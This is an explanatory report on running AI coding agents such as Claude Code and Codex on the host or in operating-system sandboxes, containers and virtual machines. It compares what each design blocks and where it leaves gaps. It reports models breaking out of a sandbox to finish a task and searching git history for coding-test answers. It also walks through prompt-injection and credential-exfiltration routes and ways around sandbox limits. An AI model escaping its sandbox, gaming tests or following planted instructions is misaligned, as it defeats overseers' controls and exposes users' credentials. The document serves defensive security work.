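# Running AI coding agents in sandboxes or directly on the host: security, friction and adoption

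## How a coding agent acts on a computer, and where limits can be placed

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read and change a project's files and to run commands such as builds and tests. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best-known examples. The agent's commands can run directly on the developer's computer (the host), with all the permissions of the developer's account, or in a sandbox, where controls outside the agent limit access to files, the network and processes. A sandbox limits the damage a harmful command can do, but it also interferes with some useful ones, because ordinary development needs credentials, package downloads and local services.

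### The agent loop

A language model only takes in and produces text, usually on a remote server, so it needs a second program, the harness, to act on a computer. For Claude Code and Codex, the harness normally runs on the host. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of tools and some facts about the machine. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting its output. The harness performs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call, and an agent can make hundreds of calls before then. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's shorter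 definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model requests the shell command `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of the source file and its test file, then an edit, and then another run of `npm test`. All three tests pass, and the model ends with a short message to the user, who typed only the original one-sentence request.

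### What one command inherits

In host execution, the agent's commands run with the full permissions of the user's account and no enforced limits. If the developer in that example has chosen it, the operating system treats `npm test` as if the developer had typed it. npm looks up the project's test script and starts it, the script starts a test runner, and the test runner loads the project's code and every library that code imports. All of these processes run with the developer's permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states the general rule: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that Codex's commands also start with a real user's permissions, until a sandbox removes some of them.

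A test suite needs the project folder, a language runtime and perhaps a local database. The account offers a good deal more:

- The home directory usually holds SSH keys, which log the developer in to servers and code hosts, and saved cloud logins in folders such as `~/.aws`. In NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the company's red team (staff who attack systems in order to find weaknesses) adds tokens in `.env` files and API keys in environment variables, which new processes often inherit automatically.
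- Command-line tools keep credentials in predictable places. The same team, in NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, reports finding tokens in git repositories and shell history while testing agents.
- The browser's profile normally sits in the home directory too, with the cookies that keep the developer logged in to websites. Some browsers encrypt these, so they are harder to use than a plain key file. A post from the authorization company Permit.io, *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, counts browser-backed sessions among the powers an agent can end up holding.
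- A process on a laptop can generally open connections to whatever the laptop can reach, which includes databases on the same machine, company services behind a VPN, and the other devices on a home or office network. Starknet, a blockchain project, warns developers about those devices as well as about stored keys.

Write access matters as much as read access. The shell runs the file `~/.zshrc` every time the developer opens a terminal, so code that a process adds to it can run long after the agent has finished. NVIDIA's team gives other examples, such as a fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin`.

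A benign test suite touches none of this. Developers also ran `npm test` with these permissions for years before agents existed, so they were already exposed to malicious libraries. With an agent, a model picks the commands and runs far more of them than a person would type, and text from strangers can influence which ones it picks.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the dangers into model misbehaviour, external attackers and user misuse. The categories overlap in practice.

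The model can get something wrong, or do more than anyone asked. Anthropic's engineers argue that better models don't eliminate this problem. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The engineers have seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's git history for the answers to a coding test. A model's mistake can also expose the computer to an attacker. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for Macs, lists malware that arrives through hallucinated package names as a risk of running agents without a sandbox. In these cases, the model invents the name of a library, and an attacker has published malware under that name.

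In prompt injection, which requires no mistake of that kind, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. This works because the harness adds file contents, web pages and command output to the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has no hard boundary between material to work on and instructions to follow. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing of trusted and untrusted text in all four agents they examined, though those were general-purpose assistants of the OpenClaw type, not coding agents. NVIDIA's red team considers this kind of attack, known as indirect prompt injection, the primary threat to coding tools. It lists several sources of planted instructions, including repositories, pull requests, git histories, the instruction files that agents read at startup, and responses from MCP servers, which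 are programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol.

Malicious packages and build scripts can do damage without deceiving the model. Installing a library can run code that its author wrote, so an agent that makes a sensible request to install a dependency may end up running an attacker's code. NVIDIA's team used this route in its own attacks, with a package that ran its payload during installation. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) therefore treats third-party scripts and plugins as untrusted code, just as it treats the commands a model writes.

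The user can also cause harm, sometimes through malice but more often through carelessness. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing unusual for the model's defences against injected text to detect. Anthropic's engineers conclude that only limits on the environment work in such a case, either a block on the outgoing request or a file boundary that keeps `~/.aws` out of reach. This seems slightly too strong, since an attentive person who saw the upload command in an approval prompt could have refused it, though an employee willing to run a stranger's script may not have been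 that attentive.

### Chance of failure and blast radius

Anthropic's engineers split the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. If $p$ is the probability that a session goes wrong and $D$ is the average damage when it does, the expected damage per session is $p \times D$. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do in any one session with the access it has. Training, injection detectors and careful review lower $p$, while isolation mostly limits the blast radius.

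Lowering $p$ is worthwhile, but failures can still occur when an agent faces repeated attacks or runs many sessions. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic has since superseded, succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, they succeeded in 5–6% of cases. If, for illustration, one session in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a company whose developers run 10,000 sessions a month should expect about one bad failure a month. The damage depends on what that session could reach. The most damage an agent could do also tends to increase as companies give agents more to do. Anthropic's engineers now describe it as routine to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

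Isolation reduces the worst possible damage only for resources it puts out of the agent's reach. If an agent in a well-built container can still push to protected branches, publish packages or deploy infrastructure, its blast radius includes everything those privileges allow, as *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization* argues. Permit.io has a commercial interest in this argument, but it follows from the definition of blast radius. Whether the damage can be reversed also matters. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is easy to undo, but according to Anthropic's documentation, these snapshots cannot undo changes to databases, deployments or other remote systems.

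A tighter boundary lowers $D$ but may raise $p$ a little, because a developer who trusts the boundary will probably read fewer commands. Being able to relax oversight is much of the boundary's appeal, and the tradeoff is usually good, though much less so if the sandbox has gaps that the developer doesn't know about.

### Approval is a different control from isolation

Approval and isolation are easy to confuse. An approval prompt lets the user decide whether an action runs, and an automatic reviewer has a model decide instead. Isolation limits what an action can reach once it runs, but doesn't determine whether it should run. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes approval and isolation as "different controls that work together".

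When an agent asks to run `npm test`, the approval prompt shows only the command, which looks harmless, so the developer approves it. The prompt doesn't show what the test files contain, and the agent may have rewritten them a minute earlier. NVIDIA's red team notes that commands like `pytest` and `npm install` amount to arbitrary code execution when an attacker has shaped their input. It adds that a harness can inspect a command before launch but cannot monitor it once a separate process takes over. The operating system, by contrast, checks each attempt to open a file or a connection while the process runs, so the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic's sandbox documentation puts it.

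Automatic reviewers have the same weakness as approval prompts, because they also judge a command before it runs. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions default to "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, found that Codex's source code used a second model to score each tool call for risk from 0 to 100 and blocked any call that scored above 80.

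Review is still useful because a reviewer can consider the purpose of an action, which a sandbox cannot do. A sandbox that permits connections to GitHub may let an agent upload a stolen key as well as a bug fix. A person or a good classifier has some chance of telling the two apart.

Codex keeps the two controls in separate settings. Its sandbox mode can be read-only, allow changes within the workspace (the project folder the agent may work on), or remove the limits altogether. Its approval policy can require a prompt for every command outside a trusted set, only when the agent tries to go outside the sandbox's limits, or never. Full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the prompts. A developer could instead turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, which lets the agent work unattended inside the workspace. Before OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows, according to Wiesen, Codex users there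 had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or turn on full access.

Claude Code's sandbox and approval controls are more entangled, because a loose approval setting can undo the isolation. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request a retry outside it. Under manual approval, the user gets a prompt. In the mode that skips prompts, the retry normally runs without one, unless the user or an administrator has turned retries off. Two of Claude Code's terms are also easy to confuse. "Auto-allow" means that commands run without a prompt because the sandbox contains them, whereas "auto mode" means that a classifier reviews actions.

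### The range of options

The main options differ in what separates the agent's commands from the host. The kernel, the core of an operating system, is important because it controls access to files, memory and the network.

| Option | Where commands run | What separates them from the host | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host execution | On the host, as the user | Nothing | Codex in full-access mode |
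| Operating-system sandbox | On the host, as restricted processes | Rules that the host's kernel enforces | Codex's default mode |
| Container | On the host, with a separate file system | The host's kernel, which the container shares | A Docker development container |
| MicroVM or full virtual machine | In a guest system with its own kernel | The software that runs the virtual machine | Docker Sandboxes |
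| Cloud machine | On a provider's hardware | A different physical computer | Claude Code cloud sessions |

The important difference is between containers and virtual machines. Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can give sandboxed code control of the whole host, while a virtual machine's separate kernel adds another barrier. A few products fall between the two, such as gVisor, which handles a container's requests in its own kernel-like program. *SideKernel* adds a class that the table omits, in which a language runtime such as WebAssembly provides the boundary. This is a poor general solution for coding agents because they need to run whatever tools a project uses.

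Stronger isolation usually takes more effort to set up. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup of Claude Code's built-in sandbox as minimal on a Mac, a development container as medium and a virtual machine as high. Cloud sessions are an exception because they need no setup, though they require a subscription and usually a connected GitHub account. Wang and Zheng, who offer a lighter alternative, object to the privileges, image management and startup time that containers and microVMs require.

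Products described as "sandboxed" can leave developers exposed to different degrees, because even those with the same kind of boundary put different things inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools run outside it under permission rules, while local MCP servers and hooks (scripts that the harness runs at set moments) have the user's full access. Codex's sandbox is on by default, but Bolin notes that it applies to Codex's own shell tool and leaves MCP tools to enforce their own limits.

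By default, both products confine a sandboxed command's writes mainly to the workspace and block network access, but let it read most of the computer. In either sandbox, `npm test` could therefore probably read an SSH key. It would have trouble sending the key anywhere directly, but if the tests printed it, the harness would send it to the model's provider, as it normally does with command output.

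Rombaut's study covered 13 open-source coding agents but excluded Claude Code, whose source is not public. Five agents ran their commands in Docker containers. Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode used the plain local shell, and Codex was the only one with an operating-system sandbox. Cline kept a hidden git record of the project so that users could roll back changes, which can reverse a bad edit but not the leak of a key. Among the agents without containers, some relied on detailed approval rules, while Aider relied mostly on the user watching. Rombaut concludes that no standard approach has emerged.

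Developers can also combine the options. Claude Code's command sandbox can run inside a container or a virtual machine. Products that Pirch and colleagues call "wrappers" run an existing agent, unchanged, inside a secure runtime. Even with a strong outer boundary, the agent can still damage whatever the developer places inside it. In most setups that includes a writable copy of the project, and the developer may later run that project's code on the host.

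## Design analysis: sandboxes built from the host's own operating system

The operating system's kernel can limit an agent's commands on the developer's own computer by blocking some of the operations they attempt. This requires no second machine image, so the commands work on the real project folder with the developer's installed tools. Codex and Claude Code both include a sandbox of this kind.

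### How a limit follows a process

A program must make a system call to open a file or a network connection. The kernel checks the request against its record of the process, which includes the user the process belongs to. An operating-system sandbox adds restrictions to that record before the command starts. Child processes inherit these restrictions, and an ordinary process cannot remove them. If the harness restricts the shell that runs `npm test`, the limits also apply to npm, the test runner and any program that a test launches. Wiesen describes the constraints on a Codex command as propagating down the process tree in this way.

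Child processes inherit the sandbox's restrictions, but a sandboxed command can sometimes get a program outside the sandbox to act for it. The `docker` command, for example, sends requests to a background service that usually has administrator rights and runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command use Docker's socket, the file through which programs reach that service, "effectively grants access to the host system". Macs have a similar problem with Apple Events, the messages that applications use to control one another. Claude Code's sandbox blocks them by default because a command that could send them could launch other applications without restrictions. A sandbox therefore has to restrict contact with other local programs, as well as access to files and the network.

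### Seatbelt on macOS, and three tools on Linux

macOS comes with a framework called Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile, which is a text file of rules about files, connections and other resources, and the system enforces those rules on the command. As OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains, Codex launches commands through the `sandbox-exec` program with a profile that matches the sandbox mode the user has chosen. Mac users have nothing to install, and changing the policy only means generating a different profile.

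Linux has no single equivalent, so sandboxes there combine several tools:

- Bubblewrap (the command `bwrap`) starts a command in its own namespaces, which are private views of resources such as the file tree and the network. It can show the command the host's files as read-only and the workspace as writable. A write anywhere else then fails, even where the user's account would normally permit it.
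- Seccomp filters system calls. A filter sees the type of call and its simple numeric arguments, but it cannot look up the file name that a call refers to. It is therefore good at blocking a whole kind of request, such as opening a network socket, and no use for protecting one particular folder.
- Landlock lets a process give up access to parts of the file system by path, without needing namespaces.

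Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described a version of Codex that used Landlock to limit writes and seccomp to block the network. Codex has since moved to bubblewrap with seccomp, and OpenAI's *Permissions* now mentions Landlock only as a fallback for systems where the preferred method doesn't work. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap, but its seccomp filter, which blocks connections to local services through Unix sockets, is optional. Linux users who haven't installed the filter lack the protection against the Docker problem described above.

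Bubblewrap can also conflict with other protections on the host. It normally needs the kernel to let ordinary users create namespaces, and Ubuntu has restricted this by default since version 24.04. Anthropic suggests adding a rule that lifts the restriction for `bwrap` alone. OpenAI suggests a quicker one-line command, but it lifts the restriction for every program on the computer. Anthropic's fix seems clearly better, since a developer who installs a sandbox for safety probably doesn't want to loosen restrictions on the rest of the system.

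### A proxy as the only way out

Developers often want a sandboxed command to reach a package registry and nothing else on the network. Seatbelt and namespaces can't enforce that rule because they don't work with domain names. Claude Code therefore uses the kernel to cut the command off from the network, and a proxy running on the host, outside the sandbox, makes approved connections for it.

On Linux, the command gets a network namespace with no connection to the real network, and a small program called `socat` relays the command's traffic to the proxy. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks nearly every connection except the one to the proxy. On both systems, Claude Code sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` so that tools like npm and curl can find the proxy. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the lists of allowed and denied domains. It also refuses names that resolve only to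 local addresses, including the one where cloud servers can often get credentials.

If a program ignores the variables and tries to connect directly, the connection fails. This is safe, but it also breaks most database clients and plain `ssh`. The code that sets up the sandbox can also have bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that an early version of the package behind Claude Code's sandbox failed to enforce the network limit when a policy named no allowed domains, so the policy that looked strictest could leave the network open. Anthropic has since fixed the bug.

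Codex disables network access by default. Its filtering proxy is a separate setting that is also off by default, so a user can easily enable network access without the proxy, which gives commands unrestricted outbound access.

### Building a sandbox for Windows

Windows has no exact equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) attributes this to a security model designed for multi-user servers, not short-lived sandboxes. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox. The team considered three existing Windows features and rejected all of them.

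AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits an application whose exact needs are known in advance. The Codex team judged it too narrow because Codex may run shells, Git, Python, package managers and any other programs the model calls. Landstrip, a sandbox program by the Linux developer Jarkko Sakkinen, does use AppContainer profiles on Windows, combined with file permissions.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. Its isolation is much stronger, but Codex has to work with the user's actual project and tools, and a separate desktop would need its own setup and some bridge to the host. Windows Sandbox is also not included in Home editions of Windows.

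Windows labels processes and files as low, medium or high integrity, and stops a process from writing to anything with a higher label than its own. OpenAI could have run Codex's commands at low integrity and labelled the workspace low to match, but then every other low-integrity process on the computer could also write to the developer's project.

#### The unelevated sandbox

The team then built its own sandbox, and at first tried to do it without administrator rights. Wiesen calls this version the unelevated sandbox.

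To limit writes, it uses security identifiers (SIDs), which are the labels Windows uses for users and groups in a file's access list. A SID doesn't have to belong to a real user, so Codex creates an artificial one called `sandbox-write` and gives it write access to the workspace. Codex then starts each command with a write-restricted token. A token is Windows' record of a process's identity and privileges, and with this type Windows allows a write only if both of these conditions hold:

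1. The user's own account may write to the file.
2. At least one SID on a short list in the token may write to it too. The list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone.

The developer's documents meet the first condition but normally fail the second, because their access lists don't give any of those SIDs write access. A folder that everyone on the computer can write to meets both. OpenAI's *Windows* describes how Codex warns users about such folders, presumably for this reason.

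Network access was harder to restrict because Codex couldn't add firewall rules without administrator rights, so the team tried to make common tools fail instead. Codex pointed the proxy variables at a dead port, replaced Git's SSH command with one that exits immediately, and placed fake `ssh` and `scp` scripts ahead of the real ones. This stopped much of the ordinary traffic, but Wiesen describes it as only "advisory", because a program could ignore the variables or open a connection itself. Claude Code sets many of the same variables on Macs and Linux, but there the kernel blocks any traffic that bypasses the proxy, a safeguard the unelevated Windows sandbox lacked.

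#### The elevated sandbox

Enforcing a network block required Windows Firewall, which could not target Codex's commands alone. Its rules can match a user, a program or an address, but not an artificial SID on a token's list. A rule for the developer's account would have blocked the developer's own network access too, and a rule for `python.exe` would have blocked network access for every use of Python on the machine. Codex therefore had to run the commands as a different user.

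In the current design, the elevated sandbox, a setup program creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and adds firewall rules that block all outbound traffic from the offline account. Commands still run with a write-restricted token, but that token now belongs to one of the new accounts. The drawback is that setup needs an administrator's approval.

Using a different account caused two further problems. Windows users cannot normally read one another's profile folders, so even simple file reads would often have failed. The setup program therefore gives the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's profile and to folders such as Program Files. It does this in the background because changing so many access lists is slow. Windows also prevented `codex.exe`, which runs as the developer, from reliably starting a restricted process under another account.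 Codex now starts a small helper as the sandbox user, and the helper creates the restricted token and launches the command.

This design properly blocks network access but is less reliable. Policies on company laptops may forbid new local accounts, firewall changes or the logon rights that the sandbox users need. Codex can then fall back to the unelevated sandbox, so two Windows developers who both run a "sandboxed" Codex may have very different protection against data theft. The separate account also interferes with some installed software. *Codex tip*, a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, traces access errors to the Microsoft Store version of PowerShell 7, which is installed for a single user, so the sandbox account may be unable to start it.

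Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation previously listed one as planned but now directs Windows users to WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows.

### What the default policies allow

The mechanism only enforces a policy, so a strong mechanism with a loose policy protects very little. The table compares Codex's usual mode for a version-controlled project with Claude Code's sandbox once the user turns it on, with all other settings at their defaults.

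| | Codex | Claude Code's sandboxed Bash tool |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes | No |
| What commands may read | Almost everything the user can read | Almost everything the user can read |
| Where they may write | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder, its subfolders, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added |
| What stays read-only inside the workspace | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Claude Code's settings, `.mcp.json`, Git's hooks and configuration, editor settings and shell startup files |
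| What they may contact | Nothing | Nothing until someone allows a host |

Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where the user has no history from which to restore a damaged file.

The read-only entries inside the workspace stop a command from changing the rules for later commands. If a command could add a hook to Claude Code's settings, Claude Code would later run that hook with the user's full access. Git hooks and editor settings carry a similar risk, because the developer's own tools act on them outside the sandbox. Anthropic's list of read-only entries is longer than OpenAI's, which doesn't include the editor folder `.vscode`. Neither list can cover build scripts, because editing those is part of the agent's job.

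### Three cases under the defaults

Suppose an agent, by mistake or because of planted instructions, tries to delete the user's documents, read an SSH key and send it to a stranger's server.

The deletion fails because removing a file counts as a write and the documents lie outside the writable folders. The kernel blocks it whether the request comes from `rm`, a Python script or a faulty test. This is the most dependable benefit of either default policy. Deletion inside the workspace still works, though, and how much the developer can recover depends on the product. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so committed work survives, but `git commit` should then need approval because it writes there. Claude Code protects only Git's hooks and configuration, so commits run without interruption, but a bad command could destroy unpushed history.

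Sandboxed commands can generally read the key. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to allow reads by default, probably because development tools keep their libraries, caches and settings all over the disk. On Windows, OpenAI's sandbox runs commands under a separate account, which would have hidden the developer's profile from them, but OpenAI deliberately restored access. A key file with stricter permissions may still be unreadable. Users can block these reads themselves. Codex's permission profiles, still in beta, can deny access to `~/.ssh` or to every `.env` file in a project. Claude Code has one setting that blocks named credential files and another that blocks the home directory and other places where users keep files, except for the working folders and any listed exceptions. But Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to block, so a user who only turns the sandbox on leaves every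 key readable. The web development firm makandra calls the sandbox "guardrails, not a jail" in its notes for practitioners, *Claude Code Sandbox*.

Whether the key can leave depends on how the user handles approvals. With Codex's defaults, the connection fails and Codex asks for permission. If the user has turned off approval prompts but kept the sandbox, the connection fails and Codex doesn't ask. Claude Code asks before connecting to a new host under manual approval. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the hosts that Claude lists for each command. But in the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy allows hosts outside the allowlist unless the user or an administrator has locked it. Someone who turns on Claude Code's sandbox and then skips the prompts, expecting the sandbox to protect them, therefore has almost no protection against this theft. Codex would protect the same person,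 except on a Windows machine that had fallen back to the unelevated sandbox.

### Why file and network limits need each other

To steal a secret, a program must read it and send it out. The default policies allow the reading, so only the network limit prevents theft. That limit is easy to remove. Course slides from UT Austin, for example, turn on network access in Codex with the comment that "installs fail without it". The comment is correct, but without the filtering proxy, a malicious package could read the student's SSH key during installation and upload it directly. The sandbox would still confine writes to the permitted folders, but that would not prevent the theft.

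Network isolation also depends on file isolation. Claude Code lets users turn off file isolation and keep the network allowlist. A sandboxed command that cannot reach an attacker's server can then add a line to `~/.zshrc` or change Claude Code's own settings. The next terminal the developer opens runs that line with no network limit, and the next Claude Code session may start with looser rules. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox, concludes that an effective sandbox needs both file and network isolation.

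The same post overstates the sandbox's protection by claiming that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Commands can read the key by default and could send it to any host the user has approved that accepts uploads. Anthropic's current documentation warns that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary".

A developer who wants to loosen the limits on either network access or file reads should therefore tighten those on the other. For example, a developer who needs open network access could first block reads of the home directory, and one who needs the agent to read widely should keep the network allowlist short and locked.

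### What Claude Code's Bash sandbox leaves outside

Everything so far concerns shell commands, but an agent has other ways to act. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* identifies the most common mistake as assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. The sandbox restricts `cat` when Claude runs it in the shell, but not the built-in Read tool, which runs inside the Claude Code process and follows permission rules. Blocking `~/.ssh` in the sandbox's file settings therefore stops `cat` but not Read. A permission rule that denies Read access to the folder stops both, because Claude Code merges such rules into the sandbox's configuration.

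According to makandra's notes, the sandbox's file settings also apply to Claude Code's file tools, but Anthropic's current documentation states that a read block in the sandbox doesn't stop the Read tool. Claude Code's settings change often, so a guide a few months old may be wrong.

Several other things also run outside:

- The built-in WebFetch tool ignores the sandbox's domain list and follows its own permission rules. If those rules are loose, Claude could read a key with one built-in tool and send it out in a web address with another, without ever running a shell command.
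- A prompt injection could direct Claude to use a local MCP server, and the sandbox would have no effect on what the server then did.
- Plugin monitors and helper commands, such as the one that fills in the status line, have the user's full access, just as hooks do. The model doesn't choose these commands directly, but someone who can change their configuration can decide what they run.

File tools are less dangerous than a shell in that they perform a fixed set of operations and don't start arbitrary programs. MCP servers have no such limit and can do whatever their authors built them to do.

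#### When the sandbox cannot start

If a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. A developer on a new Linux laptop could turn on the sandbox, forget to install bubblewrap, and work for weeks with less protection than expected. The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. Codex handles comparable failures more strictly, at least with permission profiles. On a Mac, it refuses to run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the selected policy, and on Linux and Windows it refuses policies that the available mechanism doesn't support.

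Failing open is convenient and may be tolerable for someone who still reads every prompt, but it is a poor default for anyone who uses the sandbox as a reason to stop reading them. To check the sandbox, Anthropic suggests having Claude itself run a few test commands, including one that tries to create a file in the home directory. Commands that the user types into Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so they are not a valid test.

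#### Running a command outside the sandbox

When Claude asks to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the user's approval mode normally determines whether a prompt appears, but an older permission rule can override it. For example, if the user once chose to always allow `curl` to avoid being asked about ordinary uses, that rule also approves retrying `curl` outside the sandbox without a prompt. Users can add a rule that forces a prompt for every such retry, or disable these retries altogether.

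Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. This is risky when the command acts on files that Claude can edit. If the user exempts a deployment script in the workspace, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it with full access, although the usual permission rules still apply. A repository's own settings file can also list exemptions, so a cloned project may already exempt some commands from the sandbox. Claude Code ignores a repository's exemptions only when the sandbox is what Anthropic calls "admin-required", which is set by certain managed settings or command-line options.

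For an organisation, the minimum is to turn the sandbox on centrally, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start, and stop it from retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox. Even then, the file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run outside the sandbox.

### Wrapping the whole process

Anthropic's remedy for these gaps is to run Claude Code itself inside a sandbox. The sandbox runtime, the package that confines Claude Code's shell commands, can also wrap any other program. After writing a settings file, the user starts a session with `srt claude`. Seatbelt or bubblewrap then restricts the Claude Code process and all its children, including local MCP servers and hooks. The same limits apply to the file tools, which run within that process. A single file rule at this level therefore covers shell commands, the Read tool and local MCP servers.

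| | Sandboxed Bash tool | Sandbox runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Inside | Inside |
| Built-in file tools | Outside, under permission rules | Inside |
| Local MCP servers and hooks | Outside, with full access | Inside |
| Setup | One command on a Mac, plus packages on Linux | A package and a settings file |
| Status | Part of Claude Code | Beta research preview |

Anthropic considers the Bash sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work. For sessions that skip permission prompts, it recommends the runtime, a container or a virtual machine. Sakkinen argues that the agent and its sandbox should be separate programs and processes, so that they don't share an attack surface. Running Claude Code through `srt` fits that principle better than letting the harness limit its own commands, since a manipulated or misconfigured harness can start a command without those limits.

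The wider boundary has to let more through, because the harness must reach Anthropic's servers to query the model and must write to its own configuration folder. Every process inside the boundary shares those permissions. Willison (2026) mentions an exfiltration route through `api.anthropic.com`, the address the harness needs, as one of the risks Anthropic had missed. The write permission allows a delayed version of the escape through `~/.zshrc`. A command could add a hook to Claude Code's configuration, and the hook would run without limits the next time the developer started Claude Code normally. Anthropic advises users to block writes to the specific files that Claude Code loads its configuration from, so users have to know which files those are.

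The runtime protects some files by default, including Git hooks and shell startup files at the top of the project, but coverage differs by platform. On a Mac, Seatbelt checks the rules at each write, so they also cover repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files once, at launch. If the agent then clones another repository into the workspace, the hooks in the new copy are writable, and a developer who later uses Git there could run any code that the agent or an attacker has put in them.

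## Design analysis: containers, virtual machines and cloud machines

An operating-system sandbox runs a command in the developer's own file system and restricts which files it may change. In a container or virtual machine, the command starts in a file system that holds none of the developer's files, and the developer chooses what to add. Unless someone mounts `~/.ssh` there, the command cannot read the developer's SSH key, whereas the default sandbox policies of Codex and Claude Code usually let it do so.

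Containers and virtual machines share this advantage, but they differ in how hard it is for hostile code to escape. That depends largely on which kernel handles the code's system calls.

### What an attacker must defeat

A container is a group of ordinary host processes in their own namespaces, and every system call they make goes to the host's kernel. To escape the container, an attacker whose code runs inside it therefore needs one exploitable bug in the part of that kernel the container can reach. The documentation for gVisor, a rival design, describes code in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise".

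These bugs can go unnoticed for years. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes GhostLock, a flaw that made container escapes possible and had been in Linux for about 15 years before a security company's AI tool found it. In the company's demonstration, code running under an ordinary user account gained full control of a vulnerable system in about five seconds, with a 97% success rate.

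*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products with their default settings on the same Linux server. Daytona, the one container product, reported the host's kernel version, so a published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger would work there unless the host had the fix. Ten of 28 probes in Daytona's container also returned identifying details of the host, such as its disk serial numbers. gVisor exposed two such details, one microVM product exposed one, and the other two microVMs exposed none. These details help an attacker recognise a machine but are not secrets in themselves. Daytona is a weak example of a container because it uses Docker's privileged mode, which switches off the system call filter that Docker normally applies.

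On Macs and Windows PCs, Docker runs Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel, so a kernel exploit doesn't directly give an attacker control of macOS or Windows, although it may expose any folders the virtual machine shares with the host.

gVisor replaces the kernel that a container sees. A program called the Sentry intercepts each system call and handles it with its own reimplementation of Linux, written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. If a sandboxed process asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. Some requests do need the host, and for those the Sentry makes its own call from a restricted list, which had 84 entries in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test. To break out, an attacker must exploit a bug in the Sentry and another in the host's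 kernel, and the two share no code. The drawback is compatibility, since programs cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor hasn't reimplemented. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers to run the code that Claude writes in claude.ai chats.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization hardware helps isolate this guest system from the host. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, the attacker normally has to exploit another flaw, either in the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine) or in the host code that provides its virtual disk, network card and other devices.

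A microVM keeps that code small. AWS, which developed the widely used microVM software Firecracker, says a Firecracker machine has only a network device, a disk device and a one-button keyboard, and can start in under 125 milliseconds. QEMU, the general-purpose program that Firecracker replaced, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, according to the paper *Firecracker*. Vercel, a cloud company that sells microVM sandboxes, calls microVMs the standard way for agents to run untrusted code.

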